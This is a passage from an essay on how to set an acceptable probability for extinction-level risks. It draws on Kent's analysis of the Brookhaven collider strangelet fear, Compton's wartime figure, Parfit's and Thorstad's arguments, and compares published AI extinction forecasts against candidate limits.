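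The lognormal example has the same problem. With a median of one in a million and a factor of 100 either way, there is about a 16% chance that the true probability is above the limit of 1 in 100,000. If the standard were 95% confidence, a developer could not show that the project meets the limit, and an objector could not show that it exceeds it. To succeed, the developer would have to narrow the range to a factor of about 15 either way, or make the project safer.

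Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who want restrictions must justify them. They say a liberal state shouldn't limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when some people would lose more than others. For example, restricting the open release of models would require companies and users to give up something valuable because of a speculative risk. They want governments to reject such policies and prefer measures that help even if the risk is negligible.

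A reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and that governments should also check that their policies would help if the risk turned out to be high. The appeal to freedom has the same problem. Reasonable people can reject the belief that AI won't kill everyone, just as they can reject the belief that it might, and a company that goes ahead exposes them to that risk anyway.

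Safety regulators usually place the burden of proving safety on whoever creates the hazard, as the FAA does with aircraft makers. This seems a sensible starting point for AI too, because developers have the best access to their own systems and can do the most to narrow the range of risk estimates. But an aircraft maker can prove safety with data on parts and decades of flights. If no available research could narrow the range enough for an AI system, requiring proof of safety would amount to a ban, and the regulator would have to justify it as a ban.

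How much evidence a regulator needs can also depend on the burden or harm a measure would cause. Requiring companies to report incidents or give outside evaluators access is a small burden, so a wide range whose upper end exceeds the limit seems reason enough. Stopping a project that might prevent many deaths could do much more harm, so a regulator should check whether the mean still exceeds the limit under different assumptions about the tail. For the largest harms, the proportional limit is so low that the mean of almost any honest range will exceed it, and the forecasts then add little to the decision. They matter more when a regulator weighs the risk against a benefit, because the difference between 0.1% and 5% could then reverse the decision.

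## Whether extinction belongs on the same curve

The proportional limit for eight billion deaths, 1 in 800 billion per year, comes from extrapolating a rule for industrial accidents across almost nine powers of ten. The physicist Adrian Kent made the fullest published attempt to work out an acceptable probability of extinction. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2000), he examined the safety case for a new particle collider and remarked that nobody seemed to have seriously asked how improbable a catastrophe must be before an experiment may go ahead.

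### The strangelet fear at Brookhaven

Physicists built the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York State, to smash gold nuclei together. Some people feared that it would make a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks, which ordinary nuclei lack. According to *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999), a negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, and might then become negative again and repeat the process. Once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth, and it might eventually turn the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, and theory suggested that any strangelet would be positive.

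In July 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek discussed the idea in *Scientific American*. He called a disaster "not plausible", but journalists began to ask about it. Brookhaven's director then convened four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016). The final version of their report, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues' *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, relies mainly on theory. For a disaster to happen, strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, small lumps of it would have to last long enough, the collider would have to make one, and that lump would have to be negatively charged. The four physicists thought each of these conditions unlikely.

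They also looked for evidence in nature. Cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for about five billion years, and the Moon has not turned into strange matter. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. If the Moon has survived 10²² comparable ones, the probability of disaster over those ten years should be no more than about 2 × 10¹¹/10²², or 2 × 10⁻¹¹. This estimate depends on which collisions count as comparable.

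Dar and colleagues used stars instead, because a strangelet made on the Moon might be moving too fast to survive. Two cosmic rays that meet head-on in space could make a slow one, which would drift into a newly forming star and destroy it in something like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy every thousand years. That rate limits the probability to about 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision, or 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. The last column of the table shows each bound multiplied by the six billion people then alive.

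| Evidence | Upper bound over ten years | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, iron nuclei at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Stars | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Moon, nuclei as heavy as gold at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon, iron nuclei at the collider's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon, nuclei as heavy as gold at the collider's energy | 1 (no information) | 6 billion |

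These are all upper bounds, so the true risk may well be zero. But they aren't especially cautious. If the risk equalled one of the lunar bounds, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving, so a bound at 95% confidence would be three times as high.

Dar and colleagues concluded that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Their upper bound works out at 2 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous strangelets per year, or an average of one over that period. As Kent points out, this bound is compatible with a high probability that the Earth would be destroyed within the 500 million years. The first version of the Brookhaven report made a similar mistake by describing a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the four physicists removed the phrase, and in the final version they declined to say what risk would be acceptable. By then,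 as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the original version.

### How Kent reached one in a million billion

A probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ is about an American's yearly chance of dying in a shark attack, and most people ignore risks of that size. Kent objects that, for a population of six billion, it amounts to 120 expected deaths, which is not negligible. If physicists had known the collider would kill exactly 120 people, say through radiation, no government would have let them switch it on. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. But anyone who thinks that six billion deaths are at least six billion times as bad as one has to accept the comparison with 120 certain deaths.

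Kent tests a bound by asking whether people would go ahead if they knew the true risk was that high. This test applies only when the safety case rests on the bound alone. Suppose the theoretical argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, and the bound from the stars holds even if it is. The risk over ten years is then at most 2 × 10⁻¹¹, or 0.12 expected deaths. Kent warns against simply multiplying the two, because the bounds also rest on theory and the same mistake could undermine both.

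For a limit, he turned to an existing policy. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board told operators of nuclear waste sites to keep the risk of serious harm below 1 in 100,000 per year, and to go on reducing it until it was below one in a million. It also set a separate limit of one in a million per year for unlikely natural events that could cause serious radiation injuries. Kent took five deaths as typical of the accidents these rules cover. The rest is proportional scaling:

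10⁻⁶ × 5 = 5 × 10⁻⁶ expected deaths per year

5 × 10⁻⁶ / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ per year

He rounds this to 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a million billion per year.

The result depends heavily on the starting rule. Extending HSE's limit for 50 deaths at an industrial site in the same way allows a 1-in-600-billion chance per year of six billion deaths, which is 2,000 times laxer than 10⁻¹⁵. HSE's figure is the highest risk it will tolerate, whereas one in a million is partly the level at which operators of waste sites may stop making improvements. 10⁻¹⁵ is therefore one of several defensible readings of British policy.

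Kent thinks even 10⁻¹⁵ is too high, because he assumes society is averse to large losses. He doesn't choose an exponent α. From the same starting point, α = 1.2 would give about 10⁻¹⁷ and α = 2 about 7 × 10⁻²⁵.

Kent then adds future generations. If ten billion people at a time live for 100 years each, and humanity lasts for the billion years the Earth has left, 10¹⁷ people have yet to live. That is about ten million times the number alive now, so the limit falls to 10⁻²² per year. He calls this step controversial and the calculation crude.

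He also concedes that weighing benefits might make 10⁻¹⁵ too strict. Basic physics has some chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives, and that chance need not be small compared with one in a million billion. But a laboratory that argues this way is claiming that the risk is worth taking, whereas Brookhaven had told the public that it was negligible.

### Compton's three in a million

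The best-known earlier limit is much higher. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer travelled to Michigan to see Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, because he was worried that a nuclear explosion might start a fusion reaction in the air or the sea and burn up the planet. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but that calculation "proved the figures slightly less" (quoted in Yiu, 2020, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*). About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

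Nobody has found a calculation that could have produced such a number. Three of the project's scientists argued in a 1946 report that burning air would always lose energy faster than fusion released it, but they gave no probability. Hans Bethe, who led the project's theorists, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015), the journalist John Horgan reports that Bethe had earlier told him Compton never saw the decisive calculations.

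The interview is also in doubt. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, since he apparently never corrected a story that made him look willing to gamble with humanity's future. Even if he gave it, the figure shows only what risk one physicist found tolerable during the war against Nazi Germany.

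Bethe later wrote that igniting the air was "simply impossible" and had never been a matter of probabilities. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that in 1945 nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so nobody could rule ignition out. Measurements in the 1950s showed that fusion was even less likely than the 1946 report had assumed.

Compton's figure has also changed in the retelling. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* repeats that version while reporting that the physicist Max Tegmark wants AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of an advanced system.

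### Parfit's comparison

Kent's two figures, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻²², differ only in whether future people count. Derek Parfit's thought experiment separates these views by comparing peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills 80 million more. Someone who counts only those deaths will think the difference between peace and the first war is 99 times as great as the difference between the two wars. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much the greater one, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild, and a very long human future might follow.

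Most people disagree with him unless someone draws their attention to the future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) put a version of his comparison, with 80% and 100% killed, to members of the British public. Among those who ranked the three outcomes as expected, 23% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one. This share rose to 50% when the question mentioned the long-term consequences, and to 77% when it said that survivors would go on to build a far better world. The share was 47% when the catastrophe left people unable to have children instead of killing them. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the victims and overlook the future.

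A more recent survey suggests that people don't scale probabilities to severity at all. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. The median answer was 30% in the United States and 40% in China. In a separate American experiment, the median fell from 20% to 9.5% when people first answered the same question about the death of everyone in a city of one million. A top priority is different from an acceptable risk, but these answers don't help anyone who wants to use public opinion to set the limit for the most severe harms.

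Counting future people puts a break in the curve without changing its exponent. Suppose the annual limit is p = 0.01/N, an invented figure, and the toll of extinction includes Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives. The limit for a war that kills 99% of humanity is then about 1 in 800 billion per year, while the limit for a war that kills everyone is 10⁻¹⁸, over a million times lower. The limit drops abruptly at extinction when plotted against deaths among the living, but both points lie on the same proportional line when plotted against all lives lost, including future ones. Whether extinction belongs on the same curve therefore depends largely on whether N counts future people.

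The cliff is also less sharp than it looks. If the survivors of a war that killed 99% had a 1% chance of never recovering, the expected loss would be 10¹⁴ future lives, and the limit on the war's probability would be about 10⁻¹⁶. Other disasters could also destroy most of the future's value while leaving people alive. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) lists a permanent worldwide dictatorship, a collapse from which advanced civilisation never re-emerges, and climate change that permanently shrinks the population the Earth can support. And if humanity evolved into another species that lived well, it would be extinct in a sense, but that need not be bad. If the lost future is the reason for a separate rule for extinction, the rule should cover all permanent losses of that size.

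### What irreversibility adds

Every death is irreversible, but extinction also leaves nobody to correct the limit that allowed it. If a limit for dams is ten times too lax, dams fail, and engineers find out and change the rule. Being unable to correct a limit on extinction in this way is a good reason to compare that limit with the upper end of a risk estimate, and a weaker reason to choose a steeper curve.

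Extinction also differs from most other harms when the risk recurs, because it can happen only once. A dam with a 1-in-1,000 chance of bursting each year will burst about once every thousand years on average, and people can rebuild it each time. If humanity faces a 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction each year, it will last about a thousand years on average, even if it could otherwise have survived much longer.

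Waiting also has value because extinction can't be undone, whereas a government that refuses a project this year can approve it next year. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be safe or to have a 2% chance of killing everyone, and a year's research would show which. Launching now brings a 1% chance of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths. Waiting avoids that risk, but about 62 million people die in a year, and launching now might save some of them. The two options are close if only people now alive count, but waiting is much better if future generations count too.

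### Whether possible people count

Greaves explains that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad. If the value of the world is the total well-being of everyone who ever lives, early extinction would lose nearly all of it. Other philosophers hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who are never born cannot be deprived of anything. Those who give relieving suffering strong priority over happiness may doubt that extinction would be bad at all, apart from how people would die. Some writers think extinction would be an improvement because of the harm humans do to animals.

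Kent recognized this difficulty and asked who would be harmed by the loss of future lives. He found support in the radiation board's rule that future people deserve at least as much protection as people alive now. But that rule protects people who will exist from waste that leaks in their time. It doesn't imply that people are harmed by never coming into existence, so it can't support the step from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻²².

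If possible people aren't counted, N for extinction is about eight billion, plus whatever else the living would lose, which may be a lot. When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons respondents endorsed most strongly included the loss of all human progress and a duty to protect future generations. An analyst could add such losses to N as indirect harm, but nobody has a method for deciding whether they should count as a million deaths or a hundred billion.

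Giving possible people partial weight doesn't work well either. Even at 1% of the weight of living people, they add 10¹⁴ lives to the toll, which is 12,500 times the present population. Their number determines the result unless the weight is almost zero, and people who distrust the argument in Pascal's mugging may distrust this one for the same reason.

### When continuing danger shrinks the future

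Even if future people count fully, there may not be many of them. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, uses a simple model in which each century of human life has the value v and each brings the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is then

v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

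Halving the risk for one century is therefore worth the same whether it starts at 20% or 2%. Cutting it from 20% to 10% raises the chance of surviving this century by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth five centuries, counting this one, so the gain is half a century's value. Cutting it from 2% to 1% raises the chance by only one point, but survival is then worth 50 centuries, so the gain is the same. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth ten times as much if it starts at 2% rather than 20%, so a high estimate of the danger weakens the claim that reducing it in one century has astronomical value.

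Thorstad's model would greatly change Kent's second figure. Kent assumed a reasonable chance that humanity lasts a billion years, but with a 20% risk of extinction per century, there is practically no chance of that. At ten billion lives per century, four centuries hold 40 billion lives, about seven times the six billion people Kent started with. Counting future generations would then tighten his limit about sevenfold rather than ten-million-fold.

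The expected future becomes large again if the danger is temporary. If the risk is 20% this century and 1 in 10,000 per century afterwards, the expected future is worth about 8,000 centuries. If the risk stays at 20% per century for ten centuries before falling, the expected future is worth about 1,100. Thorstad calls the idea that a short dangerous period will be followed by safety the "time of perils" hypothesis, and thinks it is probably false. So anyone who argues for an extremely strict limit on AI because the future is vast needs a reason to expect other risks to fall very low and stay there. A limit based only on the people already alive doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts.

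### Risks that remain if a technology is refused

Some officials at Brookhaven and CERN discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. An asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, and Kent puts the resulting chance of extinction at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ per year. The test would allow about a million times more risk than his own limit.

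Kent isn't persuaded by the test, though he acknowledges that many thoughtful people find it reasonable. He argues that an industry that killed an extra 10,000 people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that everyone alive will die within about 120 years anyway. He also argues that the asteroid risk is avoidable, since people could learn to deflect asteroids.

The case is much stronger if the new technology would remove the old risk. Suppose nuclear war and engineered pandemics together bring a 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, and advanced AI would end both. Refusing AI for a century would leave a risk of about 1%, so launching it with a one-off risk of 0.5% would make humanity safer. Natural risks are too small to support this argument. If AI removed only a risk of one in a billion per year, it would take five million years to make up for the 0.5% risk of launching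 it.

But AI could be delayed rather than refused for ever. Ten more years of the old risks would add only 0.1%. If safety research in that time could cut AI's risk from 0.5% to 0.3%, the total risk would be 0.4%, so waiting would be better than launching at once. The argument also assumes that AI would reduce the other dangers, but AI might make pathogens and weapons easier to design.

If extinction is possible whether or not a government allows a technology, a severity cut-off that accepts no chance of extinction forbids both choices. Its defenders then have to choose whichever option makes extinction least likely, which can mean approving a dangerous technology.

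### Kent's figure and the AI forecasts

The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.38%, or about 1 in 20,000 per year, which is among the lower published forecasts. The table compares it with each rule, using the invented limits for rules that need a starting point.

| Rule | Highest yearly probability of extinction | Forecast divided by limit |
|---|---|---|
| Probability floor of one in a million | 10⁻⁶ | 50 |
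| Asteroid test | 10⁻⁹ | 50,000 |
| Proportional, people now alive | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 40 million |
| Kent, people now alive | 10⁻¹⁵ | 50 billion |
| Proportional, with 10¹⁶ future lives | 10⁻¹⁸ | 50 trillion |
| Steeper, α = 2, people now alive | 1.6 × 10⁻²¹ | 30 million billion |
| Kent, with future lives | 10⁻²² | 500 million billion |
| Severity cut-off | 0 | any forecast above zero exceeds it |

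The comparison is rough, because Kent wrote about a single experiment and the forecast covers all AI projects. Many other forecasts don't concern extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use p(doom) for literal extinction, while others also count the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control. The expert panel's estimate of 2% by 2050 is for a disaster that kills more than a tenth of humanity. Even if only one in a thousand such disasters ended in extinction, the yearly chance of extinction would be a little under one in a million, about 800 million times Kent's limit.

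These forecasts exceed a proportional limit even if only living people count, so someone who accepts that limit can judge AI by them without deciding how much future people count. With a steeper curve or a cut-off, the forecasts exceed the limit by a wider margin.

The question matters more for a project like the Brookhaven collider. If its risk was 2 × 10⁻¹² per year, as in the example that combined theory with the evidence from the stars, it was close to the proportional limit for the six billion people then alive and 2,000 times Kent's limit. With future lives included, the risk would have been millions of times too high. A regulator who ignores risks below one in a million would not have examined the collider, even if the risk had been as high as the bound that allowed 120 expected deaths.

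Counting future people can also change how a safety budget should be divided. Cutting the chance of extinction by one in a billion saves eight expected lives among people alive today. A programme that prevents 100 deaths for the same money is better if only those people count, but if 10¹⁶ future lives are at stake, the cut in extinction risk saves ten million expected lives.

If the acceptable level of risk depends on the benefits, a forecast of 0.38% may be acceptable, since a risk of several per cent is acceptable under some of the economic models. Counting future generations need not change that conclusion much if they would share the gains as well as the risk, but it matters a great deal if the gains go mostly to people alive now, because a company would then be risking everyone's future for a benefit that lasts a few decades.
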